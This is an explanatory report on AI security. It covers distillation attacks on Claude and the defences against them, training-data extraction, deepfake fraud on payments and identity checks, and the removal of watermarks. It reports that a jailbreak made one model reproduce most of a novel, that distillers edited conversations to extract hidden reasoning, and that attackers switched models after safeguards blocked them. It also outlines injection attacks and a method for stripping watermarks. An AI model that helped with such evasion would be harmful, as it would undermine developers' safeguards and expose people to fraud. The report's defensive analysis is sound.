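Anthropic found the February campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis, sent from hundreds of accounts, suggest that somebody is collecting training data, even though one such request looks harmless. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic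 to that model within 24 hours.

None of the three companies had responded publicly or to reporters when TechInformed covered the February accusations. DeepSeek had faced similar allegations in early 2025. Javaheri and colleagues write that those allegations were later rebutted and then revived.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it has used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But it says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. On 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of the same practice, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The case that large-scale copying took place is therefore fairly strong.

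It is less clear how much the companies gained from it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can bring a huge improvement where a company lacks its own training methods, but that the benefits are very uneven. It describes most distillation as fairly benign, such as using a model to clean up existing data. The number of exchanges is weak evidence of which kind took place.

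Some of the later copying would be hard to recognise from the requests alone, because they came from real people with real tasks. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own model had written them, and saved at least some for training. This also exposed the customers' data, including passwords and surveillance records, to a company they didn't know they were dealing with.

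### Recovering training data is a different attack

A distiller wants new answers to new questions, whereas an attacker attempting *training-data extraction* wants text or images that the model memorised during training, such as a private letter or a copyrighted book. In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can reveal something sensitive. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone whose record is in the training data has had a cancer diagnosis.

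In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a book they could extract from commercial models. After a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 per cent.

Membership inference has proved much harder against language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested one of the strongest known methods on models with up to 1 billion parameters. In realistic conditions, the method's AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is random guessing. The two results are compatible because a famous book appears on the web many times and an ordinary page perhaps once.

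Copying a model can make it easier to recover the data behind it. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. An earlier method would have taken about 800,000 queries to reconstruct the faces. The team copied the model with about 41,000 queries and reconstructed the faces from the copy.

### What the defences cost

Libon and colleagues argue that judging whether a distillation defence works requires stating three things about the attacker: how many queries they can make, how many different prompts they have, and what the service lets them send and see. Rate limits and account checks reduce the number of queries, while less detailed answers reduce what the attacker can see.

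Rate limits on single accounts do little against an attacker with thousands of them. When Anthropic first accused Alibaba of copying its models in June, it counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, fewer than many programmers send. A limit low enough to stop the copying would make the service useless to those programmers.

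Checking who holds an account is more promising, because it makes each new account more expensive. Anthropic now asks some users to verify their identity if it suspects them of reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters used most, though genuine students and researchers have to pass the same checks. Identity checks also can't stop a company that gets Claude's answers without opening an account. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

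Developers can also make each answer less useful for training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, but an attacker can use a weaker model to expand the summary into a plausible version of the full reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, students trained on such reconstructions improved about as much as students trained on the originals. Anthropic's comparison of full and summarised reasoning may therefore overstate the protection if it measured the students before any further training. The students Javaheri and colleagues tested had at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

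Another defence, *antidistillation sampling*, slightly changes the teacher's choice of words to make its answers bad training material, but this also makes them worse for customers. In tests by Javaheri and colleagues, versions that lowered the teacher's performance by 10 and 30 per cent made the students perform worse at first, but reinforcement learning almost eliminated the difference. Libon and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy with a simpler method, deleting repetitive passages before training. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine defences that alter a model's output and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker.

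Anthropic reports better results from combining several measures. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that they cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent, though this presumably covers only the extraction that Anthropic can detect. One measure, a classifier that looks for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, has a reported false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. Anthropic has also reportedly banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting. Attackers can still switch models. After Claude Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempts to copy its hacking skills, Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

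Measures against distillation also affect honest customers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the classifier would block 1,000 of every million legitimate requests, and Anthropic now charges for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains another measure, which prevents many developers from keeping Claude's encrypted reasoning after they edit the earlier part of a conversation. Distillers used such edits to make Claude reveal the reasoning, but ordinary programs also make them, for example to shorten a long conversation. Developers can rewrite their software or let the service discard the reasoning, but discarding it can make Claude produce many more tokens. Distillers are also paying customers, and Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing them.

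Secret restrictions are a particular problem for researchers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it told users if a distillation check had intervened, but said it would make the model less effective for some people developing competing models without notifying them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objected that the line between developing advanced models and studying their safety is extremely blurry. A safety researcher could have published results from a weakened model without knowing it. Anthropic had hidden the restrictions partly because attackers can probe safeguards they can see, but after the criticism it apologised and made them visible.

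## Deepfake impersonation in payment fraud and identity checks

In payment fraud, attackers use AI to deceive employees who can send money. On 5 November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men who allegedly impersonated chief executives and lawyers to take about $129 million from companies. Nine months earlier, Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, had sent €95 million abroad after a similar deception.

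Both frauds depended on someone accepting a voice or a name as proof of identity. Online banks run a similar risk when they open an account by comparing a customer's video selfie with an identity card.

### How the alleged $129 million fraud worked

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) names Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit as defendants. Police arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the UK between June and September, and the US has requested their extradition. Sheetrit's lawyers say he "has no connection to this matter" (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

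Prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies between July 2024 and February 2026, typically in this order:

1. The group picked an employee, usually in accounting, with enough authority to approve a large transfer.
2. The employee received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, sent through an electronic signature service. It described a confidential deal, attached a non-disclosure agreement to sign, and named an outside lawyer to contact.
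3. The "chief executive" spoke to the employee by phone or video, with AI imitating the real executive's voice and sometimes the face.
4. The employee then spoke to the "lawyer", who was also a member of the group.
5. The lawyer told the employee which account to pay. The group controlled the account, and turned the money into cryptocurrency.

The non-disclosure agreement gave the employee a reason not to ask colleagues about the deal. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes a handwritten script that Soall allegedly kept for his calls as a lawyer. According to the script, the company up for sale was publicly listed, so loose talk could break insider trading rules. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed the agreement, the scripted answer was that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody had signed yet. Real takeovers involve this kind of secrecy, so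 an accountant who had worked on one might have found the request normal.

The lawyers' names belonged to real people, often at one of the world's 50 largest firms. An employee who searched for the name would have found a genuine lawyer, but couldn't have told from the search whether that lawyer was the caller. It isn't clear how much AI the group used for this role. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, writes that the scammers made themselves look and sound like the lawyers, while Brinsa mentions AI only for impersonating the chief executives. An accountant who has never met the lawyer doesn't know the voice, so an actor with a script could play the role without AI.

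A British financial technology company lost $11.6 million, the largest loss that prosecutors list. *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (Markovic, 2026) also lists a Florida pet food company (which lost $5.2 million), two hospital systems, a Rhode Island bank and a Massachusetts mutual fund company. These six victims lost about $32 million in total, an average of $5.3 million each. If the group's other victims lost similar amounts, only about 24 companies paid. Fraudsters who approach thousands of companies can make a lot of money even if about 99 in 100 refuse.

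Accounts differ over whether a seventh company, an investment bank in New York, lost money. Kapko counts it among the victims, with a loss of $2.8 million. Brinsa, who read the indictment more closely on this point, says an employee authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million but the bank's back office stopped it. The indictment doesn't explain why the back office stepped in. A month later, an employee at the Rhode Island bank also believed the callers, and no one stopped the transfer of nearly $2.7 million.

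### Fideuram and Arup

The Fideuram fraud began in February 2026 with a WhatsApp message to the bank's chairman, Paolo Molesini. The account below comes from two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) and from a *Corriere della Sera* report summarised in il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Fideuram and Intesa declined to comment.

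The message appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent help with a foreign deal and said the payments had to go through Fideuram for technical reasons. Molesini then got a call from a man who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, the head of a large law firm's Italian office. Molesini knew Nastasi and recognised his voice, which the fraudsters had cloned. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm gave the account details. Molesini told the finance director to pay, and most of the money went to China and Hong Kong.

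Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm after the money had left. A Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, and a court seized another €13 million in Portugal. Reuters puts the total recovered at roughly €53 million. At least €36 million is still missing. That leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained, perhaps because the Chinese bank returned well over €40 million. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and isn't under investigation.

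A day after the story broke, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reported two more fraud cases at Italian banks, one involving €24 million and the other €2 million.

The best-known earlier case involved Arup, a British engineering company. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee sent HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five accounts in 15 transfers, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

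Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage. The figures on the screen gave orders and hardly talked with the employee, so the fraud didn't need a deepfake that could hold a conversation. The number of familiar faces probably persuaded the employee.

This kind of deception is older than voice cloning. Il Giornale compares the Fideuram case with a loss of €18 million at Maire Tecnimont, an Italian engineering group. *The Economic Times* reported in January 2019 that fraudsters had approached the head of the group's Indian subsidiary and held conference calls about a secret acquisition in China. Impostors on the calls played the group's chief executive and a Swiss lawyer, and said that regulations prevented the group from making the payment from Italy. The Fideuram fraud was nearly the same apart from the voice cloning, which let the fraudsters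 deceive a victim who knew the voice of the lawyer they were impersonating.

### A voice is not a secret

*Authentication* means checking that people are who they claim to be. A system can require something only the right person knows, such as a password, or something only that person has, such as a security key. It can also measure the person's body or voice, which is called *biometrics*.

Passwords and keys work because an impostor doesn't have them, but an impostor can find a chief executive's voice and face in interviews, earnings calls and conference videos. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) treat biometric characteristics as public for this reason, and allow them for logging in only together with a physical device such as a phone or a security key.

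A familiar voice gives no protection against a forger, since anyone with a recording and the right software can now produce a match. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can replace within minutes, a person's voice can't be replaced, so every recording of it stays useful to fraudsters for the rest of that person's life.

Voice cloning needs only a short recording of the person being imitated. A speech generator trains on thousands of hours of speech from many people and learns to separate the words from the qualities that make each speaker recognisable. It can then say any text in a new person's voice. VALL-E, which Wang and colleagues at Microsoft presented in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), did this from a three-second sample. A related technique, *voice conversion*, makes one person's speech sound like another's while keeping the words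 and timing, so a fraudster can answer questions in the imitated voice.

Several contacts can also look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose an employee thinks that there is a one in ten chance that an email from the chief executive is fake. If a phone call and a lawyer's letter each had a separate one in ten chance of being fake, the chance that all three were fake would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

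But a fraudster who forges the email will also arrange the call and the letter. If the email is fake, the others almost certainly are too, so the chance that all three are fake stays near one in ten. Molesini received a message, a call and emails that agreed with each other, and the same people controlled all of them.

### How well people recognise generated voices and faces

Companies often train staff to listen for robotic speech or look for odd movements around the mouth. Controlled studies suggest that this offers little protection.

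*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. On average, people classified 55.5 per cent of items correctly, where guessing would give 50. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 48.9 to 62.1 per cent, so the data are consistent with people doing no better than guessing. Accuracy was 62 per cent for audio, 57 for video and 53 for still images, but the audio figure is very uncertain and rests on only eight results.

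In individual studies, how well people detect fake voices varies with the kind of fake. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, played English and Mandarin clips to 529 people, who spotted the fakes 73 per cent of the time. Listening to examples beforehand helped only slightly. Newer voice clones are harder to detect. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues found that listeners judged 58 per cent of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62 per cent of real voices and 41 per cent of generated voices that didn't copy a particular person.

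When payment fraud uses a cloned voice, the victim has to judge whose voice it is and whether it is real. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both judgements in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. When participants compared a clone with a real recording of the same person, they judged the two to be the same speaker about 80 per cent of the time. They recognised a clone as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time.

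People do no better with faces. In Nightingale and Farid's *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), participants classified 48 per cent of portraits correctly. A second group, taught what to look for and given feedback after each answer, reached 59 per cent. Diel and colleagues found a similar gain across studies that gave people training or technical help, where accuracy averaged 65 per cent.

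It's hard to say whether employees would do better or worse than these participants. Employees may know the boss well, and can ask something that only the boss would know. But study participants know that some of the items are fake, while an accountant at work usually isn't thinking about that possibility. Phone lines also remove some of the detail that might reveal a cloned voice.

Even at the best of these rates, employees would be a poor defence against a group that can try many targets. If each employee had a 73 per cent chance of recognising a clone, a group that called ten of them would fool at least one about 96 per cent of the time. Software for detecting fake audio has the same weaknesses as the video detectors that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested, since an attacker can adapt to it.

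Deepfake calls are already common. Markovic cites a survey by the research company Gartner in which 41 per cent of heads of information security reported at least one deception involving a deepfake on an audio call with an employee in the previous 12 months, and 36 per cent on a video call. The figures cover attempts as well as losses, but only where somebody noticed the fake.

### Where a check can interrupt the fraud

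Payment controls can work even if nobody recognises the deepfake, because they require something the fraudster doesn't control, such as the real executive's phone or approval from a colleague who wasn't on the call.

| Stage of the fraud | Check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A message or call from the "chief executive" | The employee calls the executive on a number already in the company's records | The employee uses a number from the message, or feels bound by secrecy |
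| A call with the "lawyer" | The employee calls the law firm's main number and asks for the lawyer | The employee only looks the name up and finds a real person |
| New account details | A colleague confirms the account using information the callers didn't supply | The payee is new, and the company has nothing to compare |
| Approval of the payment | A second person examines the request independently | The second person relies on the first one's word |
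| The transfer itself | The company or its bank holds the money for a day or more | Nobody uses the time to check, or the fraudster splits the payment |

An *out-of-band check* would interrupt the fraud earliest. If the New York employee had phoned the chief executive's office after receiving the email about the deal and before signing anything, the real executive would have known of no such deal, and the fake lawyer would never have had a chance to speak. But the email also supplied a lawyer to call, and calling that person can feel like checking even though the email and the lawyer both come from the fraudster.

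The check also has to reach the right person. If Fideuram's finance director had called Molesini back on a trusted number, Molesini would have confirmed the order, because he believed it was legitimate. Only a call to Messina or to the law firm would have exposed the fraud. Requiring Molesini to approve the payments with a security key wouldn't have stopped the fraud either, because his approval would have been genuine. Authentication can confirm who gave an order, but not whether that person has been deceived.

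Attackers can also interfere with the trusted channel. A criminal who persuades a phone company to move the executive's number to another SIM card will receive the employee's call, and one who has broken into the company's email can change the number in a staff directory. Both take much more work than cloning a voice, and the attacker would have to repeat that work for each target. It is easier to attack when the executive is on a long flight and the employee can't reach them. Companies therefore need a rule that employees hold the payment until the executive confirms it.

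A second approver helps most if they took no part in the calls. If two people would each stop half of all fraudulent payments, a quarter would get through if they judged independently, but half would if the second simply trusted the first. At Fideuram, the request went from the chairman to the finance director, whose job was to carry out such instructions, so the second person added little protection. The back office in New York did stop a payment that a colleague had authorised. Brinsa argues that employees who hold a transfer need to know that the company will support them even if the caller really is the boss.

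Fraudsters can also try to deceive both approvers, but this takes a second round of calls and gives the two employees a chance to talk to each other. The non-disclosure agreement is meant to prevent that conversation. A company can remove this pretext for secrecy by telling staff in advance that no confidentiality agreement ever applies between the people who approve a payment.

A *payment delay* gives the other checks time to work. Fideuram's controls found the fraud quickly, but more than a third of the money was already unrecoverable. If the bank had held the transfers until those controls finished, it might have lost nothing. Delays can also disrupt genuine business, since some deals close on a deadline, and companies tend to limit them to large payments. Arup's employee made 15 transfers averaging about HK$13 million. A rule applied to each payment separately may miss a series like that,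 so the threshold for a delay has to apply to the total sent to new payees over several days.

These controls cost little compared with the losses, and improvements in voice cloning don't weaken them. They are less effective when staff make exceptions for senior people, which is why fraudsters impersonate those people.

### Fakes shown to a camera and fakes fed in behind it

Fraudsters need bank accounts to receive the money, and many banks now open accounts online. At the press briefing where they described the Arup fraud, Hong Kong police also said that a group had used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts. The group had used deepfakes of the people on the cards to fool face checks at least 20 times.

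An automated face check has two main parts. One compares the selfie with the photograph on the identity document. The other, often called liveness detection, tries to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. In a *presentation attack*, the fraudster shows the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on another screen. In an *injection attack*, the fraudster feeds false video into the data stream behind the camera, so the bank's software receives it as if it came live from the camera.

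Defences against video shown to the camera on a screen may not work against video injected in place of the camera feed. A screen held up to a phone has reflections, a visible edge and a fine pattern where its pixels meet those of the camera, and liveness detection can look for these signs. Injected video has none of them because no screen was filmed. To detect it, the bank needs evidence of where the data came from. Its app can check whether the phone's software has been altered, or whether a program is posing as the camera and supplying a file. It can also set an unpredictable task, such as turning the head or reacting to changing colours on the screen, which a prepared video won't match.

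These measures are weaker than they sound because the fraudster has full control of the phone and can try to make it report that nothing is wrong. With software that swaps faces in real time, the fraudster can also turn their head when asked and still show the fake face. The bank shares no secret with a new customer, so it can't use anything like the code that protects Alice's messages to Bob.

### Error rates and standards

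The most familiar error rate for face checks is the *false match rate*, which is how often the software accepts a random other person as the owner of the document. The *false non-match rate* is how often it rejects the rightful owner. NIST's guidelines for identity proofing, part of SP 800-63-4, require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. Testers can learn little about deepfakes from the false match rate, because a good deepfake shows the rightful owner's face rather than a random person's. It should match the document, and more accurate matching won't keep it out.

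Liveness detection therefore has its own measures, which an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines. If a tester makes N attacks of one type and the detector accepts k of them as genuine, the *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is

APCER = k / N.

The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine users the detector wrongly treats as attackers. In deepfake-detection terms, APCER is 1 minus the true-positive rate, and BPCER is the false-positive rate. A third measure, the *impostor attack presentation accept rate* (IAPAR), is the share of attacks that get past the whole system, including the comparison with the document.

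Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector stops all 100 printed photographs but accepts 20 of 100 masks. The average error is 10 per cent, but a fraudster who knows this weakness will use only masks and succeed 20 per cent of the time.

If a laboratory makes 150 attacks of one type and none succeeds, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the attack's true success rate is below about 2 per cent. At close to that rate, a fraud group that submits thousands of applications could still open dozens of accounts.

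SP 800-63-4, which NIST completed in 2025, requires providers that check identities remotely to match biometrics accurately, detect presentation attacks and have independent testers examine their biometric software. The new version also covers injection. Providers must use technical measures to ensure that images come from a genuine camera during the check, and must look for signs of forgery in what they receive. The guidelines are written for US federal services, but private companies often follow them too.

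CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification published by the European standards body CEN in 2024, is the main European document on injection. It separates the *injection attack method*, which is how the attacker gets data into the system, from the *injection attack instrument*, which is the fake itself, such as a face swap. A laboratory has to test combinations of the two, since a system that blocks a crude fake sent by one method may accept a better fake sent by another. The laboratory must also report how many genuine users the system turns away, because a system could stop every attack by rejecting everyone. The specification doesn't itself oblige banks to buy a product that passes.

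Public figures on injection come mostly from companies that sell protection against it. iProov, a British supplier of face checks, reported in its *Threat Intelligence Report 2025* that attacks using virtual cameras (programs that pass off stored or generated video as a live camera feed) rose by 2,665 per cent in a year. A percentage that large usually means the starting number was small, and iProov can count only the attacks it detects. The figure is reasonable evidence that criminals have taken up the method, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed.

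Banks can add an out-of-band check here too. NIST's guidelines provide for notifying the applicant at a postal address, email address or phone number that the provider has validated separately. If someone used a deepfake of a real person to open an account, that person may then learn of it and object. But the notice arrives after the identity check, and it won't reach the victim if the fraudster has already had their post or phone number redirected.

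## Google's SynthID watermark and the European duty to mark generated media

Companies that run image and video generators know that their software made the output, and they can mark it before anyone downloads it. This is easier than what a bank must do when it checks a customer's face, which is to work out whether a video came from a real camera. Google marks its output with SynthID, a family of watermarks from its research laboratory, Google DeepMind. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026.

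Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark generated media. But people who want to deceive can look for a generator that leaves no mark or try to remove the mark.

### How the encoder and decoder learn

A picture file usually contains pixels and *metadata*, notes such as the date or the software used. A generator can record in the metadata that a picture is artificial, and can sign that record cryptographically. A screenshot saves the displayed picture in a new file without the original metadata, but it still copies a watermark, because the watermark is part of the pixels.

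Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the version of SynthID for pictures, which consists of two neural networks. The *encoder* takes a finished picture and returns a copy that looks the same but carries the mark. The *decoder* takes any picture and scores how likely it is to carry the mark.

Some other developers add the mark while generating the picture, which can avoid any loss of quality. Google adds its mark afterwards because it has many generators and keeps replacing them. One encoder can mark the pictures from all of them, and the decoder doesn't have to check for a different mark for each generator.

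Training the two networks involves repeating these steps over many pictures:

1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. The training software applies a random edit, such as a crop, a colour filter or compression, to both the marked picture and the original.
3. The decoder scores both versions.
4. The software adjusts the networks to reduce the decoder's errors, while limiting how visibly the encoder may change the picture.

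In symbols, training looks for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimise

the average of [ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where x is a picture, τ is the random edit, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, d is the difference a viewer would notice, and ε is the largest difference the designers allow.

This formula averages over random edits, but an attacker looks for the worst one. Designers can train against the worst edit, as they do for the deepfake detectors that resist evasion. But Gowal and colleagues consider that problem largely unsolved, so they settled for resisting attackers with limited knowledge and computing power.

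### Invisibility, robustness and payload

A watermark can also carry a *payload*, a short message that might identify the model or company that made the picture. A longer payload makes the mark either easier to damage or easier to see.

A watermark much simpler than SynthID shows why. Suppose a picture has 250,000 pixels, and their brightness typically differs from the average by 50 grey levels. The marking software raises or lowers each pixel by 1 grey level, following a secret random pattern of pluses and minuses. To find the mark, a detector subtracts the average brightness from each pixel, multiplies each result by +1 or −1 according to the pattern, and adds them all up.

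Every change matches the pattern, so the mark adds 250,000 × 1 = 250,000 to the total. The picture mostly cancels out, typically adding or subtracting only √250,000 × 50 = 25,000. The mark therefore contributes ten times as much as the picture, although nobody can see the mark. Invisible changes to a deepfake add up in the same way to fool a detector.

To store a payload of 100 bits (ones and zeros), the software must divide the pixels among the bits, which leaves 2,500 pixels for each.

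| Version of the mark | Strength of the mark | Typical interference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payload, 1 grey level | 250,000 | 25,000 | 10 |
| No payload, 1 grey level, three-quarters of the picture cropped away | 62,500 | 12,500 | 5 |
| 100-bit payload, 1 grey level | 2,500 per bit | 2,500 | 1 |
| 100-bit payload, 4 grey levels | 10,000 per bit | 2,500 | 4 |

At a ratio of 1, the detector would misread about one bit in six. Changing the pixels by 4 grey levels almost eliminates those errors, but people might notice the mark in a clear sky. The crop in the second row is harmless only if the detector can still line up the pattern with the remaining pixels, so crops and rotations defeat many watermarks. SynthID's networks learn their own patterns and fit them to each picture, but they face the same trade-off between invisibility, robustness and payload.

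DeepMind relied on people to judge whether the watermark was visible, because automatic measures of picture quality missed obvious flaws. Team members compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, with the goal that they would pick out the marked one only about half the time. Outside raters saw one version at a time and reported any flaws. Black-and-white photographs, pixel art and logos with few colours were the hardest to mark invisibly. Leaving such pictures unmarked allows a stronger mark on the rest, but the detector can't identify the unmarked ones.

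SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies, stores 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. After severe edits, its decoder still read 98.07 per cent of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly in only about 7 per cent of pictures (0.9807¹³⁶ ≈ 0.07). The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the most damaged pictures and designers can use some of the bits to correct errors in the others. SynthID also checks for the mark separately from reading the bits, so it can often detect the mark even when it can't recover the stored data.

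### DeepMind's test of SynthID-O

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with seven other watermarks on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of everyday edit at their most severe settings, and set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked photographs on average. SynthID-O detected 99.72 per cent of the marked photographs, and the next best method, Meta's Watermark Anything, detected 83.37 per cent. The gap was widest for combinations of edits, where SynthID-O detected 98.06 per cent and Watermark Anything 55.96 per cent. When the strength of the edits varied at random, the overall figures were 99.98 and 90.62 per cent.

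The settings that the team calls "worst-case" are extreme versions of edits that ordinary users make to pictures, and nobody in the test deliberately tried to remove the watermark. Google ran the test itself, using a variant for partners rather than the watermark in its own products.

An error rate of 0.1 per cent can still affect many people. Google says its users make 1 million verification requests a day, according to Rijo. If half of those requests were for unmarked files and the same error rate applied, Google would wrongly flag 500 files a day (500,000 × 0.001).

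The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many files are marked. If the other 500,000 files were all marked, only about one flag in 1,000 would be wrong. On a website that received just 1,000 marked files alongside 500,000 unmarked ones, about a third of the flags would be wrong. That is still a much smaller share than for Tau-Anchor, the detector of political deepfakes. A detector can reduce errors further by giving no answer when a score is borderline.

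### What attackers want and what they can reach

People who attack a watermark usually want to remove it from a generated picture (evasion) or forge it on a real one (framing). They might also change the payload so that the picture seems to come from a different company.

Other attacks make these easier. An attacker who copies the decoder through repeated queries can practise on the copy in private. One who steals the secret keys that protect the payload can forge marks more convincingly. Having the same picture with and without the mark also helps, because the difference shows what the encoder changed.

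Gowal and colleagues explain that the danger depends on who can use the encoder and the decoder.

| Who has access | What an attacker gains | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Google marks and checks pictures internally | Marked pictures only | The attacker can't test whether an attack has worked |
| The public can check files on Google's servers | A result for each file | The attacker can try again until the result changes |
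| Other companies can mark their own pictures | Copies with and without the mark | The attacker can study what the encoder changes |
| Anyone can download both networks | Full knowledge and unlimited attempts | Removal becomes easy, so preventing forgery matters most |

DeepMind tries to make outside attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale, but doesn't expect to stop every attacker who has full knowledge of the system. It can update the decoder when a new attack appears, but it can't strengthen the marks on pictures already online. Artists who use Glaze also can't strengthen the protection on pictures that someone has already copied.

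### The public detector and what its answers mean

In early October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone who signs in can check an image, video or audio file. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a way to recognise content from Google's AI and its partners' tools. It covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Selected journalists and researchers had been testing the tool since 2025. Google also offers verification in its Gemini app and Chrome browser.

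The website reports whether it has detected a watermark and, for video and audio, which segments carry it. A file with no detected watermark may still be AI-generated. Another company's generator may have made it, or one of the four companies may have made it before adopting SynthID. Heavy editing may also have damaged the mark, or somebody may have removed it on purpose.

Suppose people check 1,000 files, of which 400 are generated, and 250 of those have an intact SynthID mark. Even if the detector finds all 250, the other 750 files include 150 generated ones. A file with no detected mark therefore has a 20 per cent chance of being generated, down from 40 per cent before the check. That is useful for files from people who had no reason to avoid SynthID. But if everyone who wanted to deceive chose an unmarked generator, finding no mark would not show whether a particular file came from one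 of them.

According to Google, a positive result means that an AI tool probably generated *or edited* the file. A mark doesn't prove that the event in a picture never happened, because someone may have used AI just to brighten the background of a genuine photograph. Google also warns that the detector can, very rarely, flag a file that never had a mark. The company hasn't published error rates for the website.

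Opening the detector lets attackers change a picture and upload it again to see whether the result changes. Google limits the number of checks per day, bans bulk checking by software, and doesn't show a score. Hiding the score makes an attack slower but not impossible, as the researchers who copied small prediction models found. Google also keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours, which could help it notice someone testing many versions of one picture.

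### Removing the mark

Limiting queries to the detector doesn't stop an attack that never uses it. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator. Afterwards, Google's Gemini failed to detect the watermark in any of them. A faster version of the attack, which takes about half a second per picture on a powerful graphics processor, also succeeded on all 20.

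With 20 successes in 20 attempts, the researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the attack works on more than about 86 per cent of similar pictures. They used the check in Gemini, which may not behave exactly like the public website. They also tried seven attacks from earlier research, of which six succeeded on all 20 pictures and one failed on all 20. Gemini still detected the mark after the failed attack, so it is unlikely that it had simply failed to recognise the marks in the other tests. The failed attack belongs to a weak type that DeepMind says it had tested SynthID against.

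This result is compatible with DeepMind's 99.72 per cent, because a mark can survive almost every ordinary edit and still fail against someone who sets out to remove it. The attack's effect on picture quality is less certain, because Cao and colleagues measured it with automatic scores, which DeepMind had found could miss visible flaws. However, a deceived viewer usually hasn't seen the original and might not notice small changes.

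The attack also weakened other watermarks. On eight types that carry a payload, each tested on 100 pictures, it cut the average share of correctly read bits from 99.81 to 53.14 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. On a ninth type, which has no payload, the detector still found the mark in 43 per cent of pictures after the attack.

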